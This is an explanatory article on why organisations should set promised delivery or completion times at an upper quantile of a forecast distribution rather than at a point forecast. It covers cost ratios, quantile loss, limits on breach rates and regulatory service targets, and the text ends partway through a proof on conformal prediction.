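# Setting promised times from the upper end of a prediction interval instead of the point forecast

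## Promised times, point forecasts and prediction intervals

A promised time is the date or hour by which an organisation commits to do something. Online shops promise delivery dates, clinics promise waiting times, and builders and software firms promise completion dates. The organisation makes its promise before anyone knows how long the work will take, so it relies on a forecast. It can promise its single best guess, or a later time that, according to the forecast, it will meet in, say, 90% of cases. The later time is the better choice when finishing late does more harm than finishing early, provided that the forecast's probabilities are accurate.

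An online shop sells a pair of shoes with the words "arrives by June 26". Stripe's *Delivery promise*, a guide from the payments company, counts this as a promise because it commits the shop to a named date. If the shoes come on June 28, the order is a breach, which is a job that finishes after its promised time. The breach rate is the share of jobs that finish late in this sense. If the shoes come on June 22, the shop has kept its promise with four days of padding, which is the time between a job's early finish and its promised time.

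If padding pushes the promised date past June 24, a shopper who needs the shoes by then buys them somewhere else, and the shop never learns that it could have served the order. *Closing the delivery promise gap* (2026), a newsletter from the shipping software company Shippit, reports that Australian retailers advertise an average of 5.2 days at checkout, while the average delivery takes 2.2. Shippit has an interest in making that gap look large, but its example of the trouble an early parcel can cause is plausible. A buyer arranges to be at home on Friday, the courier comes on Tuesday, and the shoes go to the post office.

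*Delivery-Date Prediction*, an engineering blog post from the online furniture retailer Wayfair, describes two measures of the company's delivery promises. Wayfair compares the average number of days stated on its product pages with the average number that orders take. It also tracks what it calls the delivery rate, the fraction of orders that arrive on or before the promised date, which is one minus the breach rate. Adding days to the promise raises the delivery rate but lengthens the stated wait.

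Some writers use "over-promising" for a promise too early to keep, and others for one that allows too much time. Here it always means promising an earlier time than the organisation can reliably keep. *Sooner or Later?* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way when it warns that an aggressive delivery estimate tends to overpromise. "Conservative" also has opposite meanings. A conservative estimate is a long one in *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces*, a study of a food-delivery platform, but a short one, close to the best case, in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting* (2025), a study of parcels.

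### The forecast and the numbers inside it

A forecast distribution assigns a probability to every possible completion time. A point forecast reduces it to one value, usually the mode, the median or the mean. The mode is the most likely completion time. The median is the time that a job is equally likely to finish before or after. The mean is the average, which a few very long jobs can raise well above the median.

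A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of not exceeding. P90, the 90% quantile, is the time within which 90% of jobs finish. P50 is the median. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and its two ends are quantiles.

The reason to keep the whole distribution is that any single date is often wrong. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck, 2026) uses data on more than five million home-delivery orders from a retail partner. The partner's existing system, which estimates delivery dates from transit tables and cutoff times, predicted the exact day correctly for 49.5% of the test orders. Even the most accurate machine-learning model in the comparison was correct for only 64.4%.

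People who ask for a "best guess" seldom specify whether they want the mean, median or mode, and teaching materials define the point forecast differently. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, describes a point forecast as the most likely outcome, which is the mode. The lecture notes *Prediction interval* define it as the mean of the distribution. Software often makes the choice without anyone noticing. According to the same notes, a model trained to minimise squared errors forecasts the mean, and one trained to minimise absolute errors forecasts the median.

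Human estimators are no more consistent about what their estimates mean. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reports a survey in which software developers first estimated the effort for a programming task and then explained what their number meant. For 37% it was the effort needed if nothing unexpected happened, for 27% the most likely effort, for 5% the median, and for 9% a cautious figure that would very probably be enough. The remaining 22% did not know. A manager who passes such estimates on to customers as dates is making promises with very different chances of being missed.

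Each kind of point forecast suits a different purpose. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with an invented record of 1,000 drives to work, in which the mode is 30 minutes, the median about 37 and the mean 40. The mode is within five minutes of the actual time on 36% of the drives, compared with 30% for the median and 27% for the mean. The median has the smallest average error, at nine minutes, compared with ten for the mean and eleven for the mode. The mean is the right forecast for totals, such as the hours a commuter will spend on the road in a year. Uber's engineers also found that the right error measure for arrival times depends on how the estimate is used. According to *DeeprETA* (2022), the mean error matters when the estimate is used to set a fare, while for deliveries they also track the 95th quantile, because extreme errors make for a bad experience.

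These merits have little to do with keeping a promise. A driver who allows 30 minutes, the most likely journey time, arrives on time on only about 30% of days. The driver must allow 55 minutes to be on time on 90% of days, and about 70 minutes to be on time on 99%. But 55 minutes is a poor guess at today's journey time, because most journeys are much shorter.

The parcel data show the same trade-off. With one of Ye and colleagues' methods, the median forecast gave the correct delivery day for 60.2% of orders and caught 73.4% of those that arrived later than the retailer had promised. When they chose the quantile to put extra weight on late errors, exact-day accuracy fell to 54.3% and the share of late orders caught rose to 79.4%.

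*Choice under uncertainty* points out that a forecast is an input to a decision, and that the firm still has to weigh its risks before it decides. A promised time is such a decision. The forecaster supplies the distribution, and somebody has to decide how often the organisation can accept being late. Managers sometimes object that a distribution is no use to them because they need one number, but they can read that number from the distribution after making this choice.

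### Why the kind of best guess matters for durations

The ambiguity matters because the distributions of durations are nearly always right-skewed, with a long tail of jobs that take far more time than usual and no matching tail of jobs that take far less. If the distribution were symmetric with a single peak, the mode, median and mean would coincide, and jobs promised at that time would be late half the time.

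Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give several reasons why a job can run further over its forecast time than under it. No job can take less than zero time, but hardly anything limits how long it can take; the poet Franz Wright spent six years on a five-line poem. A project that overruns also stays exposed to further problems, which can delay it more. And slowing down adds more time than speeding up by the same amount saves. Suppose a runner covers 100 metres in 20 seconds in still air, and the wind changes the runner's speed by one metre per second. Against the wind the distance takes 25 seconds, which is five seconds longer, and with the wind it takes 16.7, which is only 3.3 seconds shorter.

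The lognormal distribution has this lopsided shape, and in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's judgement it accommodates most typical distributions of time use. A duration is lognormal when its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Consider a job whose duration is lognormal with a median of 10 days and a log standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of such jobs take between 6.1 and 16.5 days. If the organisation promises *d* days, then

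breach rate = 1 − Φ( ln(*d*/10) / 0.5 ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies at or below *z*. The same relation gives the promise for a chosen breach rate. Since 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28, P90 is 10 × e^(0.5 × 1.28), or 19.0 days.

| Promise | Days | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 7.8 | 69% |
| Median (P50) | 10.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 11.3 | 40% |
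| P80 | 15.2 | 20% |
| P90 | 19.0 | 10% |
| P95 | 22.8 | 5% |

Even with a perfect forecast distribution, a firm that promises its best guess for this job could finish late 69%, 50% or 40% of the time, depending on whether that guess is the mode, the median or the mean. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting* describes the median as "often used for customer-facing delivery promises".

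The 40% breach rate for a promise at the mean also depends on this job's spread. For a lognormal duration with log standard deviation σ, the breach rate is 1 − Φ(σ/2) for a promise at the mean and Φ(σ) for a promise at the mode. Those rates are 46% and 58% for a routine job with σ = 0.2, and 31% and 84% for an unpredictable one with σ = 1. An organisation that promises the mean therefore has a different breach rate for each type of work, without having chosen any of those rates. A promise at P90 has a breach rate of 10% for every type, as long as the forecast distribution is right.

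### The upper end of a 90% interval is P95

Forecasting software usually reports a central interval, which leaves equal probability outside each end. A central 90% interval has 5% of outcomes below it and 5% above, so its upper end is P95. Google Cloud's *Capacity Planner V1BETA API*, the reference documentation for a forecasting tool, states that the upper bound of a symmetric 90% interval is the 95th percentile and that of a 50% interval is the 75th.

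For the ten-day job, the central 90% interval runs from 4.4 to 22.8 days. Each end excludes 5% of outcomes, but the upper end is much further from the median. A planner who wants one job in ten to be late should ask the software for a central 80% interval, which runs from P10 to P90, and promise its upper end, 19.0 days. If the planner promises the top of the 90% interval instead, the breach rate falls to 5%, but every customer is quoted almost four extra days.

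Only the upper limit matters for a promise, so it is simpler to ask for that quantile directly. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen call a statement such as "90% likely to take less than 55 minutes" a one-sided prediction interval, or pX prediction. In their commuting example, the two-sided 90% interval is 23 to 60 minutes. Its upper limit is five minutes higher than the one-sided limit, which is a smaller instance of the same discrepancy. They also note that some organisations plan projects at P50 and set the budget at P85.

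### An interval for the average is not an interval for one job

Minitab's *Types of confidence intervals used for prediction*, a help page for statistical software, defines a prediction interval as a range for a single response and a confidence interval as a range for the mean response. The two look much alike, but a promised time calls for a prediction interval because each customer is waiting for a single response.

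Suppose the organisation has records of 400 past jobs of the ten-day kind, and their average equals the true mean of 11.3 days. Individual durations have a standard deviation of about 6.0 days, so the standard error of the average is 6.0/√400 = 0.3 days, and a 90% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 10.8 to 11.8 days. Someone who treats 11.8 days as a safe upper limit because the interval is labelled "90%" will be late on 37% of jobs, compared with 40% if they had promised the mean.

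Using the upper end of the confidence interval as the promised time works slightly worse with more data. With 10,000 past jobs, the organisation knows the average almost exactly, so the upper end of the interval falls to 11.4 days. That is too close to the average to be a safe promise, and the breach rate rises to 39%. The prediction interval hardly changes, because the next job can still take 20 days however many past jobs are on record.

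## Why the best promise is an upper quantile when lateness costs more

The best quantile for an organisation to promise depends on two costs. Let *L* be the cost for each day a job finishes after its promised time, such as refunds, complaint calls and lost repeat business. Let *E* be the cost for each day a job finishes before it, such as storage or a courier's trip to an empty house.

If *L* is 4 and *E* is 1 for the ten-day job, an organisation that promises the median would do better with a slightly later promise. Half of its jobs finish after the promised time, and each day added to the promise saves 4 on those jobs. The other half finish before it, and each added day costs 1 on those. On average, an added day therefore saves 2 and costs 0.5. At P90 only one job in ten is late, so an added day saves 0.4 and costs 0.9 on average, and an earlier promise would be better. The saving and the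 cost are equal at P80, where both are 0.8.

The same argument works for any pair of costs. Write *F*(*d*) for the probability that the job finishes within *d* days. The average cost of promising *d* days is

*C*(*d*) = *L* × (average days late) + *E* × (average days early),

where an early job counts as zero days late and a late job as zero days early. As *d* increases, this cost changes at the rate

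*C*′(*d*) = *E* × *F*(*d*) − *L* × (1 − *F*(*d*)).

*F*(*d*) rises with *d*, so the rate is negative for short promises and positive for long ones. The cost is lowest where the rate is zero, which happens when

*F*(*d*) = *L* / (*L* + *E*).

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio. Here it is 4/5, so the best promise is P80, and the breach rate at that promise is *E*/(*L* + *E*), or 20%. The derivation does not depend on the lognormal shape, so another distribution would change the number of days at P80, but P80 would still be the best promise.

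| Promise | Days | Average days late | Average days early | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 7.8 | 4.15 | 0.61 | 17.2 |
| Median (P50) | 10.0 | 2.84 | 1.50 | 12.8 |
| Mean | 11.3 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 11.2 |
| P80 | 15.2 | 1.10 | 5.01 | 9.4 |
| P90 | 19.0 | 0.56 | 8.21 | 10.5 |
| P95 | 22.8 | 0.29 | 11.72 | 12.9 |

A promise at P80 costs 27% less than one at the median and 16% less than one at the mean. A promise at the mean makes the average days late and early equal, which is sensible only if that is the goal, and here each late day costs four times as much as an early one. Too much padding is also expensive, and a promise at P95 costs about as much as one at the median.

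The best quantile to promise depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the costs are equal, it is the median. P90 is best when a late day costs nine times as much as an early one, and P95 when it costs nineteen times as much. You can therefore ask a manager who insists on P95 whether a late day does nineteen times as much harm as an early one.

Few organisations know these costs exactly, but a rough estimate of their ratio is enough to get most of the benefit. Suppose a firm believes the ratio is 4 and promises P80, but the true ratio is 9. Its average cost is 14.9, about 12% more than the 13.3 it would incur at P90, the best promise. Promising the median would raise the average cost to 27.0.

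The rule minimises average cost and does not assume that the organisation dislikes risk. The padding comes entirely from the difference between *L* and *E*. A firm that particularly fears very late jobs has a reason to add more padding. Baker and Trietsch (2019) represent that fear in *Research Notes for Chapter 7*, a companion to their scheduling textbook, by adding a cost that grows with the square of the days late.

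### From newspapers to waiting times

Operations researchers call this calculation the newsvendor problem. *Research Notes for Chapter 7* traces it to a 1946 US Navy report, in which Morse and Kimball considered a newsboy who buys papers at 2 cents and sells them at 3, without knowing how many people will want one. An unsold paper loses 2 cents and a missed sale loses 1, so the critical ratio is 1/(1 + 2), and the newsboy should stock the 33% quantile of demand. Morse and Kimball concluded that he should stock less than the expected demand, but did not state the general formula. When the critical ratio is below one half, as it is here, the best choice is a quantile below the median.

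A call centre makes a kind of promise when it announces a waiting time to callers. Jouini, Aguir and Dallery (2015), in *Call center delay announcement using a newsvendor-like performance criterion*, estimated the distribution of each caller's delay and chose the announcement that minimised a newsvendor-type cost, with separate penalties for announcing too short and too long a wait. They compared this with announcing the mean delay, using waiting-time data from a real call centre. An estimator based on the Erlang distribution, which describes the total of several random service times, performed well for a range of ratios between the two penalties.

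Shah, Wikum and Pender (2019), in *Using Simulation to Study the Last to Enter Service Delay Announcement*, define this cost with one rate for each minute a caller waits beyond the announcement and another for each minute the wait falls short of it. They argue that the first rate should be at least as high as the second because callers mind an unexpectedly long wait more than an unexpectedly short one. This assumption is plausible, but their simulations did not test it. If the first rate is twice the second, the critical ratio is 2/3 and the best announcement is P67 of the caller's wait. Shah and colleagues considered only announcements that mix the wait of the last caller to reach an agent with the long-run average wait. They found that a higher penalty for announcing too short a wait increased the best weight on the last caller's wait. Such a mixture can reduce the cost without being P67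 of any particular caller's wait.

### Training a forecast on the cost of the promise

An organisation can build the two costs into the forecasting model itself. Pinball loss is an error score for a quantile forecast. For a forecast *q*, an outcome *y* and a target probability τ, it equals

τ × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is later than the forecast, and
(1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if it is earlier.

With τ = 0.8, the pinball loss is 4 for a job that finishes five days after the forecast and 1 for a job that finishes five days before it. If τ is the critical ratio, the average cost *C* equals the average pinball loss multiplied by *L* + *E*. In the example, P80 has an average pinball loss of about 1.9 and an average cost five times as large.

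Quantile regression fits a model by minimising this loss over past jobs, just as ordinary regression minimises squared errors. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles with the Extremal Consistent Loss Functions* (2017) credits the method to Koenker and Bassett, who published it in 1978. The model can use whatever the organisation knows about a job, such as its size, its destination or the current backlog, to set a promised time for it. The organisation does not have to estimate the rest of the distribution.

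When managers assess past promises, the score they use also has to match the quantile they promised. If they use mean absolute error for the ten-day job, the median's error is 4.3 days and P80's is 6.1, so P80 appears 41% less accurate even though it has the lower cost. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, warns that this kind of mismatch can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In the paper's simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who always predicted a value close to zero had a slightly lower mean absolute error than one who knew the true mean.

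Scoring forecasts by percentage error leads to even worse promises. Gneiting cites a 2007 survey in which 44% of respondents in businesses and organisations used the absolute percentage error, more than used the absolute or the squared error. This measure divides each error by the actual outcome, so it penalises errors more heavily when the outcome is small. For the ten-day job, Gneiting's formula for the forecast that minimises it gives 7.8 days, which is the mode and has a 69% breach rate. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance which quantile or average to report, or which score will be used to judge them.

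### Adding a cost for every promised day

A long promise can drive away customers, such as the shopper who needs shoes by June 24, even when the job takes every promised day. *E* does not include this loss, because the shop incurs *E* only when a parcel arrives early.

Seidmann and Smith (1981), in *Due Date Assignment for Production Systems*, modelled a workshop that promises every job the same lead time, counted in days from the job's arrival. The total cost has one part that rises with the promised lead time, one proportional to lateness and one proportional to earliness. They proved that a single lead time minimises the average total cost, and their method works with any distribution of completion times, including one taken directly from past records.

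If the lead-time cost is a constant amount *a* for each promised day, the best quantile has a simple formula. For every job,

promised days = actual days + days early − days late.

Multiplying both sides by *a* shows what the extra charge does. The part that depends on actual days is the same whatever the organisation promises, so it cannot affect the choice. What remains adds *a* to the cost of each early day and subtracts *a* from the cost of each late day. Replacing *E* with *E* + *a* and *L* with *L* − *a* in the critical ratio gives

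*F*(*d*) = (*L* − *a*) / (*L* + *E*).

*Research Notes for Chapter 7* uses the same identity to turn a trade-off between short promises and lateness into one between earliness and lateness. In *Safe scheduling*, Baker and Trietsch (2009) had already shown that a general form of the first trade-off includes the second.

With *L* = 4 and *E* = 1, a charge of 0.5 per promised day lowers the best promise from P80, at 15.2 days, to P70, at 13.0. A charge of 1 lowers it to P60, at 11.4 days, which is almost the same as the mean. At 1.5 the best promise is the median, and higher charges make it earlier still. If the charge *a* is at least as large as *L*, each promised day costs at least as much as the lateness it could prevent, so the best promise under the formula is immediate completion, which is always late. Baker and Trietsch rule this case out by assumption.

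The best promise is therefore above the median only if *a* is less than half of *L* − *E*, so it is not enough for *L* to be larger than *E*. This makes *a* the number most worth measuring for a firm whose customers compare dates before they buy, and the firm can estimate it only from how customers respond to longer promises.

### Costs that do not rise evenly with each day

Some costs of lateness do not depend on the number of days. A shop that refunds the delivery charge on any late order pays the same for one day as for ten. Adding a flat fee *u* for each breach changes the condition for the best promise to

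*E* × *F*(*d*) = *L* × (1 − *F*(*d*)) + *u* × *f*(*d*),

where *f*(*d*) is the density, the share of jobs per day that finish around day *d*. The density matters because an added day of promise avoids the fee only for jobs that finish during that day. All the other late jobs are still late and still incur the fee. The best quantile now depends on how tightly the outcomes cluster, so jobs with the same costs can have different best breach rates.

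Costs can also rise faster than the number of days. If they grow with the square of the error, and a late job costs four times as much as one that is early by the same number of days, the best promise is an expectile. Across all jobs, the average days early is then four times the average days late. A quantile depends only on how many jobs finish on each side of it, but an expectile also depends on how far away they finish.

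The table shows the best promises for three jobs that have the same median of 10 days but differ in log standard deviation σ. In the first two rows, each day a job finishes early costs 1. In the second row, the flat fee is the only cost of lateness.

| Cost of lateness | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per day | 11.8 days, 20% late | 15.2 days, 20% late | 23.2 days, 20% late |
| Flat fee of 20 per breach | 13.5 days, 6% late | 14.9 days, 21% late | 12.9 days, 40% late |
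| Squared days, weighted 4 to 1 | 11.4 days, 26% late | 14.9 days, 21% late | 27.9 days, 15% late |

With a flat fee, the most unpredictable job gets the shortest promise of the three. Its outcomes are so spread out that adding a day prevents few late orders, so it is cheaper to pay the fee on 40% of them. If the cost instead rises with the square of the lateness, this job justifies more padding, because its long tail of very late outcomes becomes extremely costly. Applying P80 to all three jobs would set the wrong promises under either cost structure, although the error would matter little for the middle job.

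Uber's 2022 arrival-time model used a compromise between these penalties. *DeeprETA* describes training it on an asymmetric Huber loss, which squares small errors and penalizes large ones at a constant rate per minute. One parameter, δ, sets the error size at which the penalty switches from one form to the other. A second, ω, weights early arrivals by ω and late ones by 1 − ω, so a value below 0.5 penalizes lateness more. The engineers wanted this asymmetry because arriving late is worse than arriving early, and they wanted the constant rate for large errors to make the model less sensitive to outliers.

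A forecast trained this way errs on the late side, but ω does not determine how often the actual time exceeds it. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, proves that the best forecast under a loss of this kind approaches a quantile as δ shrinks to zero and the matching expectile as δ grows without limit. For ω = 0.2, those limits are P80 and the expectile in the table, so the breach rate would go from 20% to 26% for the predictable job and from 20% to 15% for the unpredictable one as δ grows. A company can accept this if it wants a generally useful estimate that errs on the late side. If it wants to promise passengers a 20% breach rate, pinball loss is the more direct choice. *DeeprETA* noted that estimates for users might call for a set of quantiles or expectiles, but its accuracy tests used absolute errors, which treat early and late arrivals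 alike.

### When the lower end is the safe one

Planning for the upper end of an interval is safe only when the harm comes from a job that takes too long. For anaesthesia staff who are breastfeeding, the danger is an operation that ends too soon. They need breaks to pump milk, and a colleague can relieve them during an operation if enough of it remains. In *Percentages of Cases in Operating Rooms of Sufficient Duration*, Titler, Dexter and Epstein (2021) asked how many operations at a large teaching hospital could be relied on to last at least 45 minutes, long enough for a 30-minute break starting 15 minutes into surgery.

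The researchers fitted a lognormal distribution to three years of past operations for each type of procedure and calculated a time that 95% of future operations should exceed. They compared these lower bounds with about 30,000 operations from the following year. Of those operations, 72% lasted long enough for a break, but the lower bound was at least 45 minutes for only 39%. At the ambulatory surgery centre, where operations are short, the figures were 56% and 18%. A manager who looked only at how long operations usually last would have counted on many breaks that might not have been possible.

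The bounds were accurate, with 4.9% of operations shorter than their bound against an intended 5.0%. This is good evidence that a hospital can forecast the edge of a distribution well enough to plan with it, though the figure is an average over many procedures and comes from a single hospital.

The safe number to plan on depends on who is using it. For one kind of prostate operation, the median duration was 274 minutes, the fitted 5% quantile was 176, and P95 on the same fitted curve is about 427. To be right 95% of the time, someone arranging a break should count on 176 minutes, while someone telling the family when surgery will be over should allow 427. The critical ratio, *L*/(*L* + *E*), handles both cases. If an early finish is nineteen times as bad as a late one, the ratio is 1/20 and the best number to plan on is P5.

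### What the rule takes for granted

The critical ratio gives the cheapest promise only if four premises hold.

1. The costs are constant per day: the tenth late day costs the same as the first, and likewise for early days. A manager can test this by asking whether one job five days late is as bad as five jobs one day late. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology did something similar with temperatures. As Taggart reports, staff judged that five errors of 1°C were preferable to a single error of 4°C and four perfect forecasts, so a constant cost per degree did not suit them. An organisation that cannot price lateness at all can set a maximum breach rate instead.

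2. The promise changes neither demand nor the work. The derivation moves the promised time while the jobs and their durations stay the same. In reality a later date may send customers elsewhere, and staff may slow down when they have more time. The charge *a* allows for lost customers only if each added day loses the same amount of business. Jouini and colleagues left callers who hang up or ring back out of their queueing model, although a long announced wait may well lead callers to do both.

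3. The quantile is right for this job. A P80 taken from all past jobs may be too early for a large order in a busy week and too late for a small one in a quiet week. Wein (1988), in *Due-Date Setting and Priority Sequencing in a Multiclass M/G/1 Queue*, cites simulation studies in which workshops performed better when they set dates from the job and the current congestion than from the job alone. A shortage of past jobs also matters. Titler and colleagues calculated that the safe lower bound for the prostate operation would be 175 minutes with 99 past cases but only 124 with three, because three cases leave the distribution itself so uncertain.

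4. The organisation can judge jobs one at a time. The total cost must be the sum of what each job costs by itself. If one late job delays the next, or a finished part has to wait for another, the cost of a promise depends on other jobs too. *Research Notes for Chapter 7* describes how Britney, in 1976, applied the newsvendor rule separately to each activity in a project. That required assuming that every activity's effect on later work could be included in its own lateness cost, and that the next activity would wait for its scheduled start even if the previous one finished early.

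## Capping the share of late jobs instead of pricing lateness

Many organisations never put a price on a late day. They set a limit on how often they may be late, and Wein gives the example of companies that aim to deliver 95% of their jobs on time. For a single job, such a limit leads directly to an upper quantile. If the job may be late with a probability of at most *p*, its promise must satisfy

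1 − *F*(*d*) ≤ *p*,

and the shortest promise that does so is the (1 − *p*) quantile. A 5% limit on the ten-day job gives P95, or 22.8 days, and implies a critical ratio of 0.95 even if the manager who set the limit never named any costs.

A limit on the average over all jobs is different, because it does not determine the promise for any one job. Suppose a workshop knows that nine of its next ten jobs will take exactly 2 days and the tenth will take 30. It is allowed to be late on up to 10% of jobs, and it wants the shortest possible average promise. If it promises every job its true time, the average promise is 4.8 days and no job is late. If it instead promises the tenth customer immediate delivery, knowing it will break that promise, the average falls to 1.8 days and exactly one job in ten is late, which is within the limit.

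### Limiting the number of late jobs or the days of lateness

Wein's 1991 paper posed two problems, both of which minimize the average promised lead time. The first limits the share of jobs that are late, and the second limits the average number of days late.

Wein did not solve either problem exactly, but proposed a rule for the first that avoids knowingly making promises that will be broken. Each job's promised time is the upper quantile of its own completion time, given its type and the queue it joins. Wein tested this on a simulated machine that was busy 80% of the time and handled two kinds of job, one taking twice as long as the other on average. At most 5% of jobs could be late. A single promise for every job had to be 23.5 times the shorter kind's average processing time. With a separate quantile for each job, the average promise was 12.4 times that processing time.

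Spearman and Zhang (1999) proved in *Optimal Lead Time Policies* that, under a limit on the share of late jobs, when the system is highly congested the best policy quotes times that cannot be met. They called this unethical. They also proved that, under a limit on average days late, the best policy quotes longer times as congestion grows, and every job has the same probability of being late.

The difference comes from what a longer promise achieves under each limit. Take the completion times as given, and let λ be the number of promised days that the workshop will add to avoid one breach. Under the first limit, the best promise for each job minimises

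*d* + λ × (1 − *F*(*d*)).

A promise of zero days is certain to be late, so its total is λ. If the queue is so long that every realistic promise has a higher total, the workshop gets the lowest total by promising zero days. This happens because lateness adds λ to the total whether the job is one day late or fifty, so if a job will be late anyway, the shortest promise gives the lowest total.

Under the second limit, let μ be the number of promised days that the workshop will add to avoid one day of lateness. The best promise now minimises

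*d* + μ × (average days late).

Adding a day to the promise raises the objective by 1 and lowers it by μ × (1 − *F*(*d*)), so the best promise gives every job the same probability of being late, 1/μ. When congestion shifts a job's possible completion times later, its quantile moves later too.

The table applies this to a workshop that is sometimes congested. Every completion time is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.5, and 10% of jobs are late overall under both sets of promises.

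| Workshop when the job arrives | Share of jobs | Median time | Shortest average promise | P90 for every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 60% | 5 days | 12.1 days, 4% late | 9.5 days, 10% late |
| Busy | 35% | 10 days | 20.5 days, 8% late | 19.0 days, 10% late |
| Congested | 5% | 40 days | 0 days, 100% late | 75.9 days, 10% late |
| All jobs | 100% | | 14.4 days, 10% late | 16.1 days, 10% late |

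To get the shortest average promise, the workshop quotes zero days for congested jobs, which then account for half of the permitted breaches. Here λ is 71.5, so the workshop lengthens its promises for quiet and busy jobs until avoiding one more breach would take more than 71.5 promised days. For congested jobs, even the most efficient promise, about 52 days, takes 74 promised days for each breach it avoids. Compared with quoting P90 for everyone, quoting zero for these jobs shortens the average promise by 1.7 days but raises the average days late from 0.5 to 2.5.

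A real firm would name a plausible early date rather than zero, and its customers might stop believing it. But the incentive also appears in practice. In *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, Milner and Olsen describe a call centre that gave its contract customers priority only in off-peak hours, when they needed it least. They showed that, in the approximation they analysed, this was rational under contracts that specify a percentile of delay, because prompt answers in quiet hours counted as much as prompt answers in busy ones. According to WashU's summary of the research, *Some phone agreements have a catch* (2005), contract customers could even get worse service than they would have had without one.

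Penalizing lateness does not always remove the incentive to quote unrealistically short times. *Customer order lead times for production* (2000) modelled a sales department that is penalized both for quoting a long time and for delivering late. For any combination of the two penalties, some distributions of job times made an unrealistically short quote the best choice. This tended to happen when job times were long on average or varied a lot. By contrast, when both penalties are a constant amount per day, the best quantile does not depend on the distribution, so long or variable job times cannot by themselves make a hopeless promise the best choice. A manager who replaces a limit on the share of late jobs with penalties therefore has to check how the penalties grow with each day.

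### Applying the limit to each job or group

The simplest remedy is to apply the limit to every job, as in the last column of the table. The average promise is then 12% longer, and a customer who arrives when the workshop is congested is told to expect 76 days and can decide whether to go elsewhere.

A limit on the probability of lateness is hard to check because whether a finished job was late does not show how likely lateness was when the workshop made its promise. A contract or an audit therefore has to count breaches over a group of jobs. Wein's formulation allows a separate limit for each type of job. *Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements* (Baron and Milner, 2009) introduced an agreement that measures service over a short period such as a rush hour, and compared it with agreements that measure each individual's service or a long-run average.

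Whether separate limits work depends on how the jobs are grouped. Separate limits for two sales regions would achieve little if both regions had the same mix of quiet and congested weeks, because the workshop could still meet each limit while letting jobs from congested weeks run late. A separate limit for jobs that arrive in congested weeks prevents this. In the example, quoting zero would make every job in that group late, which would exceed the limit.

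Another remedy is to limit the average days late across all jobs. Spearman and Zhang showed that the best promises then give every job the same probability of breach, without any separate limits. They note that this policy is easy to compute and already widely used. In the example, a limit of 0.48 days late on average puts every job's promise at its P90.

A natural alternative is to give every job the same expected number of days late. A job that arrives during congestion would then need a higher quantile than one that arrives in a quiet period, because its possible delays are longer. In Wein's simulation of the second problem, this rule led to an average promise of 9.5, while promising each job a fixed multiple of its expected time led to 8.9, with slightly less lateness. The difference is close to the sampling error, but it is consistent with Spearman and Zhang's later proof that giving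 every job the same probability of being late is better.

Firms that cannot estimate a quantile for each job can use a rougher method, adding the same safety margin to every job's expected time. *A Simple, Robust Leadtime-Quoting Policy* examined quotes under limits on the share of jobs on time, on lateness, and on lateness relative to the time quoted. In simulations of more complex production systems, a constant margin performed reasonably well on these measures. It does not give every job the same chance of being late, but the promised time still gets longer when the queue does.

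### How late the late jobs are

Even a limit on each job's probability of being late doesn't account for how late the job is. For example, three kinds of job might have lognormal durations with the same P90 of 19.0 days but log standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. If a firm promises 19 days for all of them, one job in ten of each kind is late. The late jobs overrun by an average of 2.0 days for the first kind, 5.6 for the second and 14.8 for the third, so their average total duration is about 21 days for the first kind and 34 for the third.

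In finance, the quantile is called value at risk, and the average of the outcomes beyond it is called expected shortfall. The first gives the boundary of the worst 10% of cases and the second describes what those cases are like. For promises, the two parts combine as

average days late = breach rate × average lateness of the late jobs.

For the second kind of job, the average lateness is 10% × 5.6, or 0.56 days. The same average could come from 56% of jobs being one day late, or from one job in fifty being four weeks late. A manager who knows only the average cannot tell these cases apart, so the breach rate is worth reporting alongside it.

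Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, regulates both how many letters arrive late and how late they are. In July 2025 it lowered Royal Mail's target for First Class letters delivered the next day from 93% to 90%, and the target for Second Class letters delivered within three days from 98.5% to 95%. But many people had waited weeks for letters, so Ofcom also required 99% of mail to arrive no more than two days late. Royal Mail Wholesale's *Ofcom publishes its decision on universal service reform* gives the resulting limits as three days for First Class and five for Second Class, effective from April 2026.

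This backstop limits a second, higher quantile of delivery time. It gives Royal Mail a reason to deliver a First Class letter that has already missed the next day, which the 90% target alone does not. Among the slowest 1% of letters, however, one that takes four days counts the same as one that takes four weeks. To discourage the longest delays, a regulator would need a measure that grows with each late day.

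### Preparing for the worst outcome in an interval

Promising the upper end of an interval means preparing for the longest duration in the interval. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is the best way to act for someone who wants to guarantee a result with high probability, even though the worst case rarely happens.

Kiyani and colleagues' decision maker chooses an action before learning the outcome, and each combination of action and outcome has a utility. The decision maker wants the highest utility level that an action will reach with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted risk of falling short. An expected-utility maximiser would instead choose the action with the highest average utility. Kiyani and colleagues proved that their decision maker can find the best action from a well-chosen prediction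 set, a set of outcomes that contains the true one with probability 1 − α. The decision maker finds each action's worst utility within the set and takes the action whose worst utility is highest.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof for a single case, which is easy to follow with α = 10%.

1. Take any set that contains the outcome with a probability of at least 90%. An action's utility is at least its worst value within the set whenever the outcome falls inside, so the action reaches that value with a probability of at least 90%.

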